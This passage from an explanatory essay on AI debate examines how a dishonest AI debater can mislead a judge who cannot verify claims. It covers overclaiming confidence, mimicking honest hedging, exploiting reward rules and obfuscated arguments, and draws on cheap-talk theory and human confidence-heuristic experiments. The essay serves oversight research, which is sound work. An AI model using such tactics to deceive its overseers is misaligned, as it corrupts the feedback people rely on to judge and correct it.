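# Confident dishonest debaters against honestly uncertain ones when claims cannot be checked

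## What a debate is and what changes when claims cannot be checked

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described the idea at OpenAI. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to give accurate feedback to systems that know more than the people overseeing them. Most experiments have existing models debate and count how often the judge picks the right answer. A few also train the debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate to train a Google DeepMind model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge.

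Debate is appealing because an opponent with the same knowledge can point out a lie that the judge would have missed. This helps only if the judge can then see that it is a lie. In the hard case, the judge can check nothing, one debater states a falsehood with full confidence, and the other truthfully says it is unsure.

### From question to reward

In the original game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning. Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose their answers, which may be the same. Most later experiments instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one.

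In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran a version of debate with human debaters, who had read a science-fiction story that the judge had not. The judge began by stating how likely each of two answers seemed. Each debater wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's, then everyone took turns. A debater had 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be quotation from the story, and the software marked genuine quotations so the judge could rely on them. After each round the judge gave a new probability, then either stopped or accepted a small penalty to hear more.

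Debaters are commonly rewarded in one of two ways. The first is a plain win or loss. Kenton and colleagues smooth this slightly by sampling the judge model eight times and rewarding each side with its share of the votes, so a side with six votes gets 0.75 and its opponent gets 0.25. The second bases a debater's reward on the judge's final probability for its side. Bowman (2023), in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, gives the example of a judge who ends up 75% confident in answer A, which gives debater A a small positive reward and debater B a small negative one. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used the judge's confidence itself as the reward, after finding that two transformed versions of it produced slightly weaker debaters. Michael's group used the base-2 logarithm of the probability,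 which gives a debater 0 if the judge is certain of its side, −1 at 50% and −2 at 25%. The debaters' scores therefore depended only on what the judge came to believe, while the judge's score, also logarithmic, depended on the probability the judge had given to the correct answer.

When a debate is scored only as a win or a loss, a debater gets the same reward whether the judge leans 51% their way or is sure. Irving and colleagues worried that a losing debater might therefore gamble on a misleading argument, just as a Go player who is behind will start a large, risky fight because a heavy defeat counts the same as a narrow one. They suggested graded scores as a possible remedy.

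To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, with a 50% chance that it is the right one, and nobody argues back, though the judge can usually ask questions. This imitates a bad case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the training rewards answers that merely sound true. Arnesen and colleagues added a variant, double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither speaker sees the other's. The difference in results between double consultancy and debate measures the effect of refutation.

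### What a refutation rests on

The proposal depends on the premise that, in the words of Irving and colleagues, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. They illustrate it with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until it reaches a statement the judge can assess, and the side with no further answer then gives up.

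Suppose, for example, that the question is how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. No judge could count them. But if Alice lies about the total, she must also lie about the count in at least one half of the range, and Bob can point out which half. She then has to give counts for the two halves of that half, and Bob again points out a false one. After enough rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes debate in general as a process in which strong agents break a difficult question down into disagreements that a limited judge can resolve.

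The last step of a debate is therefore a check, and debate designs include a way to make one. In the 2018 paper's experiment, the debaters argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing its pixels one at a time to a judge that could not see the rest. They could choose which pixels to reveal but could not lie about them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave their debaters a tool that verifies quotations and told the judge to trust only verified ones. Bowman says that without such checks, training debaters to win would push them towards making things up. He expects them to back factual claims with evidence, such as scientific papers or code that the judge can run, and he wants a judge who has not seen satisfactory evidence to stay at 50-50 even when one side argued much better.

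Theoretical work on debate also depends on checking. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model in which the debaters report elementary facts about the world and the judge can verify any one of them. They left lies about those facts out of the analysis because a debater gains nothing from a lie that the opponent can point out and the judge can test and penalise. That reasoning is sound, but it no longer applies when the judge cannot check the facts. Irving and colleagues concede in an aside that there is no useful debate about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Even if both debaters watched it land, no further question can reduce their disagreement to something the judge can see.

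(A lie can also survive where checks do exist. *Obfuscated arguments* are arguments with a flaw somewhere inside that the opponent can locate no better than by guessing, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains, so the opponent cannot tell the judge where to look.)

"Uncheckable" covers several situations, and it matters which one a judge is in. The judge could check some claims with more time or money, by reading a long document, hiring an expert or repeating an experiment. Even a stated probability can sometimes be checked. In a protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, described by Holland and colleagues, one debater states the probability of each step in a computation, and the other may challenge any of these numbers. The verifier then draws many fresh samples of the disputed step and compares the observed frequency with the stated probability. This works because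 the verifier can rerun the step as many times as needed.

Other claims become checkable only with time. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a fact "latent" for an observer who has no direct access to it. Their example is Neptune. Astronomers had inferred the planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but it stayed latent for them until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846. Forecasts also become checkable later, so anyone who pays for them can withhold the money until the outcome is known.

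Some claims will never be checked, because the evidence is gone or nobody could collect it. Friedl and colleagues think some facts of interest will probably always remain out of direct reach. Developers cannot give a model direct feedback on its answers about such facts, because they have nothing to compare the answers with.

### The lost ship

In an invented case, a ship goes missing in a storm, and two debaters disagree about whether it had turned back before the storm reached it. Both have read the shipping records. The judge cannot see the records or verify quotations from them. The honest debater says there is a 70% chance that the ship had turned back, which is what a careful reader of the records would conclude. The other debater has the same evidence but claims to be 99% confident that it had not.

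If the judge could open the records, the honest debater would point to any entries that make 99% absurd, and the debate would work as its designers intended. With the records closed, each debater can say that they support its claim. The wreck may be found next year or never, so for now the judge can only compare the debaters' percentages or tones of voice. The judge may then fall back on the confidence heuristic, the habit of assuming that the more confident speaker is better informed.

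Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. They required that argument because otherwise a debater could plead ignorance on every question and debate would be useless. For conclusions that rest on several pieces of weak evidence, they suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. They added that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. Both suggestions suit the honest debater in the ship case, but the judge would need the records to decide whether 30% doubt is justified or whether 99% is an overstatement.

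### Being right, being honest and being sure

The honest debater may not be the one who is right. In the ship case, there is a 30% chance that the ship did not turn back. In that case, the dishonest debater's claim was true, but the debater was still dishonest because it did not believe what it said. The honest debater leaned the wrong way but reported its view accurately.

A claim is correct if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. *Truthful AI* (2021) makes this distinction and calls a system "undeluded" if its beliefs are true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty separately from accuracy. It takes a model's belief to be the answer the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie, and counts a lie when the model contradicts that answer under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power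 tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but, if anything, less honest (−0.60).

Confidence is another separate matter, and that benchmark mostly does not measure it. It records whether a statement affirms or denies a claim, and it treats noncommittal wording as no clear answer. A model that believed a claim at 70% and asserted it at 99% would pass as honest, because its statement and its belief agree in direction. This is overclaiming, or stating more confidence than one has, and it misleads a judge who has to weigh two numbers as much as many outright lies do. The dishonest debater in the ship case both reverses its belief and overclaims.

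Debate experiments rarely make these distinctions. Michael and colleagues use "honest debater" to mean the one assigned the correct answer. Khan and colleagues found that models won more often when arguing for correct answers and took this as a sign that telling the truth is easier than lying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, object that a debater is lying only if it disbelieves what it says. A debater assigned the wrong answer may believe it, and could then argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the right one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, come closer to the ordinary sense of honesty. In what they call open debate, one debater defends the answer that the same model gives when asked directly. Even this design determines only which side the debater takes, not how sure it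 is.

A further gap, and the larger one for the ship case, is that the debater with the correct answer usually has no reason to be unsure. Khan's group kept only questions on which every annotator with unlimited reading time had chosen the correct answer and rated it unambiguous, so a debater that has read the story can be certain. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) assigned a true statement to one debater and a false one to the other, and required each to keep to a line of argument that fits its side. They had good reason to, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position, but the rule also discourages the concessions that an honest, uncertain debater would make. Experiments like these compare a correct debater with an incorrect one, and both are free to sound sure.

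### Calibration and the Brier score

It takes many claims to judge whether a speaker's stated confidence is justified, because a single claim made with 70% confidence could turn out either true or false. A speaker is calibrated if 70% of the claims they make with 70% confidence turn out true, and likewise for every other confidence level. Suppose a debater makes 200 claims with 70% confidence in each. If 140 turn out true, the debater is calibrated at that level. If only 110 do, the true rate is 55% and the debater is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

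Calibration compares confidence with the truth. Another measure compares a model's wording with its inner confidence, and *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) calls this faithful calibration. Researchers estimate inner confidence by asking the model the same question repeatedly and seeing how often its answers conflict. On the usual scale, 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the inner confidence and 1 means a perfect match. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts leading models at 0.5 to 0.7. A debater could score 1 and still be badly calibrated if it faithfully reported inner confidence that did not match the truth.

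The Brier score grades a single probability by squaring the gap between it and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the event is "the ship turned back". The honest debater's 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the ship did turn back and 0.7² = 0.49 if it did not. The dishonest debater has in effect put 1% on the event, which scores 0.9801 if it did and 0.0001 if it did not. If the chance that the ship turned back is 70%, the honest debater's expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The dishonest debater's is about 0.69, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect to do best by stating their real probability.

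All of this arithmetic depends on what happened to the ship, but the usual debate rewards use the judge's opinion instead. If the judge ends at 60% for "did not turn back", a win-or-loss reward gives everything to the dishonest debater, while a reward equal to the judge's probability gives it 0.6 and the honest debater 0.4. The result can differ in Kovařík and Carey's model, where an answer can be a number and a debater gains by being closer than its opponent to the judge's final belief. The same judge puts 40% on the ship having turned back, which is 30 points from the honest debater's 70% and 39 points from the dishonest debater's 1%, so the honest debater wins. If the confident denial pushes the judge below 35.5%, the honest debater loses under this rule too, whether or not the ship turned back.

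## What a judge can infer from stated confidence in theory

### Taking both reports at face value

Suppose the judge in the ship case assumes that both debaters are saying what they think, and one gives a 70% chance that the ship turned back while the other gives 1%. A judge with no reason to prefer either debater could take the mean, which is about 36%.

Forecasters sometimes average log-odds instead. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, so a probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0. Here the two log-odds are 0.85 and −4.60. Their mean is −1.87, which converts back to a probability of 0.13.

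If the dishonest debater had denied the claim with only 70% confidence, both methods would have given 0.50. Overclaiming therefore lowers the judge's estimate to 0.36 with the simple mean or 0.13 with averaged log-odds, without adding any fact about the ship. No denial can push the simple mean below 0.35. Averaged log-odds have no such floor, and with them a denial at 99.9% confidence would lower the estimate to 0.05.

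Log-odds are popular because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. In one version of Kovařík and Carey's model, the judge starts from a prior belief in log-odds and, for each fact a debater reveals, adds a term that measures how much likelier the fact is if the answer is yes than if it is no. If the judge in the ship case started at 50% and treated the two reports as facts of this kind, the result would be 2%. But the reports are not independent, because both debaters read the same records, and the dishonest debater's report does not reflect what that debater read. The judge in the model updates only on the revealed facts and ignores the debaters' own answers.

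### Confidence as a clue to honesty

A more careful judge asks why a debater would sound so sure. Suppose the judge knows that exactly one debater is honest and at first thinks each equally likely to be the one. Honest debaters sound sure with probability s, dishonest ones with probability d, and the two choices are independent. When one debater sounds sure and the other hedges, there are two explanations. Either the sure debater is honest and the hedging one dishonest, which has probability s(1 − d), or it is the other way round, which has probability (1 − s)d. The chance that the sure debater is honest is therefore

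s(1 − d) / [s(1 − d) + (1 − s)d].

If honest debaters sound sure 40% of the time and dishonest ones 90% of the time, then when only one debater sounds sure, the probability that this debater is the honest one is 0.04/0.58, or about 0.07. The judge therefore gives the 1% report a weight of 0.07 and the 70% report a weight of 0.93, which puts the probability that the ship turned back at 0.65. This is close to what the records support, even though the judge has not seen them.

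The confidence heuristic is the same calculation with the opposite assumption. A judge who thinks that honest debaters sound sure 90% of the time and dishonest ones 40% of the time gives the sure debater a 93% chance of being honest, and ends up at 0.06. The judge's conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on s and d, which the judge can learn only from earlier debates where someone eventually found out who had been honest.

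Even a judge who knows the correct s and d can't rely on them for long, because the dishonest debater can adapt. Suppose the judge believes s = 0.4 and d = 0.9. If the honest debater hedges, the dishonest one has a 7% chance of being believed if it sounds sure and a 50% chance if it hedges too. If the honest debater sounds sure, hedging raises the dishonest debater's chance from 50% to 93%. Hedging is better in both cases, so training the dishonest debater to win would make it hedge more often. If d fell below s, sounding sure would become a sign of honesty, and the dishonest debater would gain by sounding sure again. This incentive to change disappears when d = s. The formula then gives one half, tone carries no information, and the judge in the ship case is back at 0.36.

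(The mimicry need not be complete, because a 99% denial, if believed, moves the judge further than a 70% denial. Let h be the chance the judge gives to the sure debater being honest. The 99% denial leaves the judge at 0.70 − 0.69h, while a 70% denial leaves the judge at 0.50. Overclaiming pays as long as h is above 0.29. A judge may therefore stay somewhat suspicious of confident debaters, but in this pairing the suspicion only gets the judge to 0.50, well short of 0.70.)

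A dishonest debater mimicking honest uncertainty would also have to hedge on the right questions. If honest debaters are usually sure about arithmetic and unsure about shipwrecks, a debater that hedges 60% of the time on both will stand out. But a debater capable enough to need this kind of supervision can probably learn which questions to hedge on.

### Why a rule in favour of hedgers fails

Suppose the judge announces in advance that when only one debater hedges, the hedger wins, and that a coin toss decides when both sound alike. With s = 0.4 and d = 0.9, this rule picks the honest debater 75% of the time. Once dishonest debaters learn the rule, they always hedge. The honest debater then loses every debate in which it is sure and wins half of the rest, which is 30% overall, compared with 50% if the judge tossed a coin every time.

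Honest debaters that are rightly sure lose under this rule. Suppose the records contain a harbour master's entry showing that the ship came back into port before the storm. The honest debater says it is 99% sure that the ship came back, the dishonest one says there is a 60% chance that it never turned back, and the rule gives the win to the dishonest debater. The honest debater could avoid this only by understating what it knows, so training with this rule would also teach it to be dishonest.

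Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, defends a related but more modest norm in a reply to abramdemski (2020) on the AI Alignment Forum post *How should AI debate be judged?* He thinks the judge should rate "I don't know but I suspect X" above "definitely X" when the debate has no room left to examine X and X is not easy to establish directly. This is sensible advice about what the judge should conclude, but as a way of choosing between debaters it has the same weakness as the rule above, because it cannot distinguish a debater that is sure for good reasons from one that is bluffing.

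The post itself is about a different clue, the order of speaking. If the first debater may choose any answer and the second must choose another, the first will usually take the true one, and a judge who knows this will start trusting whoever speaks first. abramdemski imagines two AIs disagreeing about the sum of a long list of numbers. The first says 92 and refuses to support its answer, because the judge already trusts it and further claims would only give its opponent something to attack. The second says 91, breaks the sum into two halves and loses. As with tone, the judge relies on a sign that usually goes with honesty instead of on evidence, so a debater with that sign can win without giving any evidence.

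The order problem has a fairly easy remedy. Vanessa Kosoy's reply assumes a yes-or-no question with one debater assigned to each side, so the judge can't infer who is right from who speaks first. No similar remedy works for stated confidence. Removing every percentage and every "probably" from the transcript would also remove the honest debater's answer, because that answer is a probability, such as 70%.

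### Cheap talk and shared aims

Economists call messages cheap talk when they affect payoffs only through what the listener then does. In the standard model, which *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) traces to Crawford and Sobel (1982), an informed sender talks to an uninformed receiver, who then chooses an action. The sender cannot commit in advance to telling the truth. Stated confidence that nobody can check fits this model well, because a debater can say "99%" as easily as "70%".

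Cheap talk can still be informative. Suppose two rescuers have to decide whether to search north or south for a missing boat, and they agree to follow whichever of them is more confident. One has evidence that makes north 70% likely, and the other has separate evidence that makes south 80% likely. Together, the evidence makes south 63% likely. They go south if both speak honestly, but if the first rescuer exaggerates by saying 99%, they go north and their chance of finding the boat drops to 37%. Exaggerating hurts the exaggerator too, so each has a reason to be accurate and can take the other's confidence seriously. Colleagues, friends and relatives often share an interest in the outcome like this, so a habit of trusting confident people could be reasonable among them.

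A debater's reward, by contrast, does not depend on finding the ship. *Information Design in Cheap Talk* (Lyu and Suen, 2022) shows that whether talk is informative depends more on how the sender's payoff varies with the true state than on whether sender and receiver rank the possible actions alike. The payoff of a debater rewarded by the verdict does not vary with the truth.

*Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) analyzes a case very close to debate. The sender wants the receiver's action to be as high as possible. The receiver wants the action to match the truth and loses the square of the gap between them, much as a judge does under the Brier score. If one message led to a higher action than another, the sender would send it whatever the truth was, and the receiver would learn nothing from it. In a single round, the only equilibria are therefore "babbling" ones, in which the message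 is unrelated to the truth and the receiver ignores it.

### Rewards that depend only on the verdict

If the judge sees only what the debaters say, no reward can make honesty strictly the best policy both for a debater that believes 70% and for one that believes 1%. Let b be the debater's private probability that the ship turned back, m everything it says, and n everything its opponent says. The judge sees only m and n, so the debater's average reward is some function R(m, n), which depends on neither b nor the fate of the ship. For honesty to be strictly best, the first debater would need R("70%", n) to be greater than R("1%", n), and the second would need R("1%", n) to be greater than R("70%", n), which cannot both be true.

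It makes no difference whether R is a plain win, the judge's probability or the logarithm of that probability. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) finds more generally that in cheap talk, when senders don't care about the truth, nothing the receiver does can make them strictly prefer an informative strategy. A debater may still tell the truth out of indifference, or because earlier training made it honest, but the reward does nothing to keep it honest. According to the paper, this can change if the payoff depends even slightly on the truth. Penalties for error are therefore the obvious remedy when the outcome later becomes known.

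The proof has one gap. Both debaters have read the same records, so a debater's belief helps it predict what its opponent will say, and it may adjust its report accordingly. The report then depends on what the opponent says, and reflects the facts about the ship only if the opponent is already honest.

Suppose a rule for picking the winner between two debaters treats both sides alike and uses only what they say. If a coin decides who speaks first, the debate is a symmetric game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and the payoffs don't depend on what the records contain. When the number of possible statements is limited, each player in such a game has a strategy that wins at least half the time on average, whatever the opponent does. The dishonest debater can use this strategy too, so no such rule, including one that considers tone, can give the honest debater better than even chances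 against an opponent that plays as well as possible. The mimicry argument is one example of this result.

Kovařík and Carey avoid this conclusion because their debaters can only reveal true facts. The available arguments therefore depend on which possible world is real, and the winner can too. They show that a debate finds the true answer if each side has enough turns to reveal every fact that the question depends on. If the judge could verify nothing, however, the judge's belief would stay at its prior. Their scoring rewards answers close to the judge's belief, so the best answer would be that prior. With a judge who starts at 50%, a debater that ignored the records and said 50% would beat one that truthfully reported 70%.

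*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) draws the same distinction using mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested players to good outcomes. It treats debate as a case of "partial verification", where the true state of the world limits what each player can do. Even partial limits can help a judge infer what is true. Stated confidence has no such limit, because a debater can claim to be 99% sure whatever the truth is.

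Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, apply cheap-talk theory to debates between language models. They prove that competitive debate always has a babbling equilibrium, in which the judge does no better than without the debate. They point out that this worst case is compatible with the experiments by Khan's and Kenton's groups in which debate helped judges, since real debaters may settle into a more informative pattern, and Khan's judges could also rely on verified quotations.

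In the paper's experiments, models debated whether an AI-written answer contained a mistake. Competing debaters often made up evidence and overclaimed. For four of six pairs of models, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better model working alone, on a measure that mainly rewards catching every mistake. A collaborative version, in which each debater added missing evidence and conceded good points, did better than the competitive one. This fits the theory about shared aims, but the collaborative debaters were also told to check quotations and look for flaws in their own claims, so the change of aim may not explain the whole gain. The theory also assumes that debaters are rewarded for how much they tell the judge about the right answer. In the experiment they were only instructed to behave that way, and nobody could give that reward in a debate about the ship without knowing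 what happened to it.

Even if the judge finds out whether a claim is true, a reward based only on winning can still favor the overconfident debater. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* gives the example of a claim whose honest probability is 98%, while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The claim turns out true 98% of the time, and each time it does, the dishonest debater looks better.

### Can the honest debater expose the overclaim?

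The honest debater can challenge the 99% by asking what in the records justifies such certainty, and the dishonest debater will have to answer. Modern debate protocols are built around this kind of challenge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes one in which honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In that protocol, the opponent can find a flawed sub-claim and put it to a human judge, but the judge must be able to see the flaw.

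Cross-examination is the most developed tool for making a debater commit to one meaning. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, introduced it at OpenAI after watching dishonest human debaters avoid refutation by being vague. In one debate about a floating iceberg with an air bubble in it, "the iceberg" meant the ice alone or the ice and the air together, depending on which part of the argument was under attack. In cross-examination, the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater from earlier in the debate. The copy does not know how the debate has gone since, so it can't tailor its answer. The opponent may ask roughly ten times and show the judge whichever answer it likes. A dishonest debater must then either answer consistently, which fixes its meaning and lets the opponent attack the false part, or contradict itself in front of the judge.

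This requires a debater that can be copied, claims specific enough to contradict one another, and a judge who can recognise the contradiction. The theoretical argument also assumes that each debater knows what the other knows, so that the honest one can predict the other's answers and ask the right question. Two copies of one model roughly meet that condition.

In the ship case, cross-examination could catch a debater that invents its evidence as it goes along. If one copy says the captain radioed at noon and another says the radio was broken, the judge can see the contradiction without opening the records. Cross-examination would do much less against a bare overclaim such as "99%", because every copy can repeat the same number. A story prepared before the first turn would also survive. The honest debater might even look worse to the judge, because a model that is unsure could say 65% in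 one copy and 75% in another, and its opponent could point out the difference.

The dishonest debater can make the same accusations as the honest one. When the honest debater says that 99% overstates the evidence, the dishonest debater can say that 70% understates it and that its opponent is hedging to look careful. Barnes and Christiano describe a mathematical version of this stand-off. RSA-2048 is a very large number whose prime factors nobody can find. The honest debater uses a standard test to prove that they exist. The dishonest debater picks a size X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but cannot say which. The dishonest debater can reply that one step of the honest proof is false, and that it can't say which either.

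They doubt this example would fool a judge for long, since the honest debater could explain why a mistake in its own proof would be easier to find. In their debates about physics problems, however, they found dishonest arguments that they could not tell apart from honest ones. When they broke two honest arguments into dozens of smaller claims, the largest disagreement over any final claim was about 100% against 96%. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which they considered unreasonable to expect. A debater can therefore win a long argument by repeatedly overstating its confidence by a few percentage points, an amount small enough not to look absurd.

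Kovařík and Carey suggest that the debaters could hold a separate debate about whether one of them is arguing fairly, but warn that it may be harder to judge than the original question. In the ship example, that debate would also depend on records the judge can't read. Some honest debaters would have trouble even with a judge who could read them. Barnes and colleagues dropped a question about how a slinky falls because their debaters knew the right answer from videos but couldn't explain it. The researchers did not expect debate to work when a debater has evidence but no explanation.

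In the replies to abramdemski, Christiano advises judges to mostly ignore a claim when the debaters could defend it and its opposite equally well in the time they have. In the ship example, the judge would therefore stay at 50%. The false 99% then doesn't mislead the judge, but the judge also ignores the honest debater's 70%, which was the only accurate information available.

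## Experiments on people judging confident and hesitant speakers

People rarely treat a firm claim and a hesitant one alike, although a judge would have to do so to follow Christiano's advice to disregard whatever both sides could defend equally well. In experiments with financial advisers and courtroom witnesses, listeners who knew little else about two speakers favoured the more confident one by up to two to one, and often turned against that speaker after learning of a mistake. How far these results apply to a debate depends on whether the listeners in the experiments could check anything and whether they thought the speakers had a reason to exaggerate.

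### Advisers who are right equally often

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers. Both advisers estimated how likely each stock was to rise, and the students were told how the predictions turned out. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated. According to Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, the other predicted the same direction for every stock but with about 15 percentage points more confidence, saying 80% where the first said 65%. Each adviser picked the right direction for 18 of the 24 stocks.

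Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, according to the Wake Forest University press release *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). In two of the experiments, confidence also affected how knowledgeable the students thought the advisers were. In the third, it affected how many correct predictions the students thought each adviser had made, though the actual numbers were equal. Price and Stone attributed these results to the confidence heuristic.

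The students may also have chosen the overconfident adviser because they compared the two advisers stock by stock. Suppose the calibrated adviser gives every stock a 75% chance of rising, the overconfident one gives 90%, and 18 of the 24 rise. The overconfident adviser is then closer to the outcome for 18 stocks and further away for only six, although that adviser's average Brier score is worse (0.21 against 0.19). Barnes and Christiano's 99.99% claim raises the same problem. Sah and colleagues add that the students apparently had no money at stake and did not have to make predictions of their own, so they may not have paid close attention to the record.

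### Partners who want the same answer

Price and Stone did not know that Thomas and McFadyen had already used the term "confidence heuristic" in a 1995 theoretical paper about people who want to reach the same decision but have different information.

Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, tested the heuristic with pairs of students who earned money together. In the first experiment, 28 pairs tried to identify a criminal among nine photographs. Each partner had a police-style composite picture that the other could not see. On the key trials, one partner's picture closely resembled one of the photographs and the other's resembled none. The partners had two minutes to talk. Each got 40p if both chose the criminal, 20p if both chose the same innocent person, and nothing if they chose different people.

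The partner with the good picture prevailed on 61% of trials and the partner with the poor one on 32%, and they failed to agree on the other 7%. People with a poor picture chose the criminal only 7% of the time in a pilot study without discussion, but 60% of the time after talking to a better-informed partner. Discussion slightly hurt people with a good picture, who chose correctly 73% of the time alone and 66% after talking, because a badly informed partner sometimes talked them out of the right answer.

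The partners had many facial details to argue about, including ears, eyebrows and a possible earring, so evidence and tone both affected the outcome. In the second experiment, 41 pairs therefore compared the sizes of simple shapes, which have fewer details to describe. The well-informed partner prevailed on 86% of trials and the other on 8%. A third experiment, with 39 pairs, compared conversation in person with instant messaging. The researchers had expected messaging to weaken the effect, because it removes voices and faces, but they reported in The Conversation that messaging worked equally well. This matters for AI debates, which usually reach the judge as text, because confidence can sway a judge who hears no voice.

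These experiments varied how much people knew and let their confidence follow from it. Nobody had a reason to bluff, since misleading a partner would have cost the bluffer money too. Pulford and colleagues limit the heuristic to cases where speakers have no reason to bluff. They expect a customer to be unimpressed by a used-car dealer who says confidently that a car will last another five years, because the dealer wants a sale, but they did not test this.

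### Advisers who compete for customers

Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, ran three studies of people selling advice. In the first, several advisers competed for buyers, and in the second, each adviser had one customer. Advisers were overconfident in both studies, and overconfidence helped them sell, but they were more overconfident when they competed. In the third study, competition also increased overconfidence when some advisers were better than others.

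Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* reprints a 2009 press report on an experiment by Moore that closely resembles these. Over eight rounds, participants guessed people's weights and could buy an estimate from one of four advisers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was but not the estimate. The more confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and the advisers' answers became increasingly precise as the game went on. This escalation disappeared when buyers could only accept or decline a single adviser's estimate. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but the advisers' confidence had a stronger effect on their choices.

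Customers rewarded advisers by choosing them, and advisers responded to that reward within eight rounds. Some of the excess confidence may have been sincere. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) note that advisers, like everyone else, tend to overestimate their own accuracy, but also cite evidence that some advisers exaggerate deliberately because they expect to benefit. Customers lose out in both cases. Of all the human studies, these come closest to the incentives of a debater, who also needs to be chosen over a rival. But the advisers were not assigned opposite answers, and they gained nothing from a customer being wrong.

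### When a mistake comes to light

Confidence can also make a speaker less credible after a mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a court transcript in which the key witness was either absolutely sure or openly uncertain. In half the versions, the witness also made a mistake, saying that a thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Readers found the sure witness more credible than the uncertain one when there was no mistake, but less credible when there was. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) reports that readers were as likely to reach a guilty verdict when the prosecution witness was uncertain and made the mistake as when the witness was sure and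 made none.

The second experiment is more like a debate. In it, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from two witnesses, one confident and one not. At first they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. These mistakes had nothing to do with the accident, so a judge who cannot check a speaker's main claim may still learn something about the speaker from a mistake about a minor one.

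In the ship case, for example, the judge might be able to look up the phase of the moon on the night of the storm. If both debaters got it wrong but only the dishonest one was certain, a judge who reacted as these readers did would trust the dishonest debater less. This works with witnesses who don't know which of their statements someone will check. But a debater that knows what the judge can look up would be accurate about the moon, and no more certain than it should be, and would overclaim only about the records.

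*The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun, 2008) reported two later experiments in which people again chose between opposing witnesses to a car accident. It found that the reason for a mistake also matters, because credibility depended on whether the witnesses had been justified in believing what they said. *Speaker trustworthiness* (Pozzi and Mazzarella, 2023) repeated one of these experiments online and added a second. Its two witnesses disagreed about which car had caused the accident, but named the same man as a passenger. One witness was confident about everything and the other was unsure about the passenger. Participants rated each witness from 1 to 6 and said whose account they believed. They did this before learning anything more, again after learning whether the witnesses had named the right passenger, and again after learning how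 good the witnesses' evidence had been.

| Participants | What they had just learned | Credibility of the confident / hesitant witness | Share who believed the confident witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | Only the two accounts | 4.38 / 3.79 | 63% |
| | Both named the wrong man | 2.67 / 4.10 | 22% |
| | The man had an identical twin who knew the driver | 4.07 / 3.94 | 63% |
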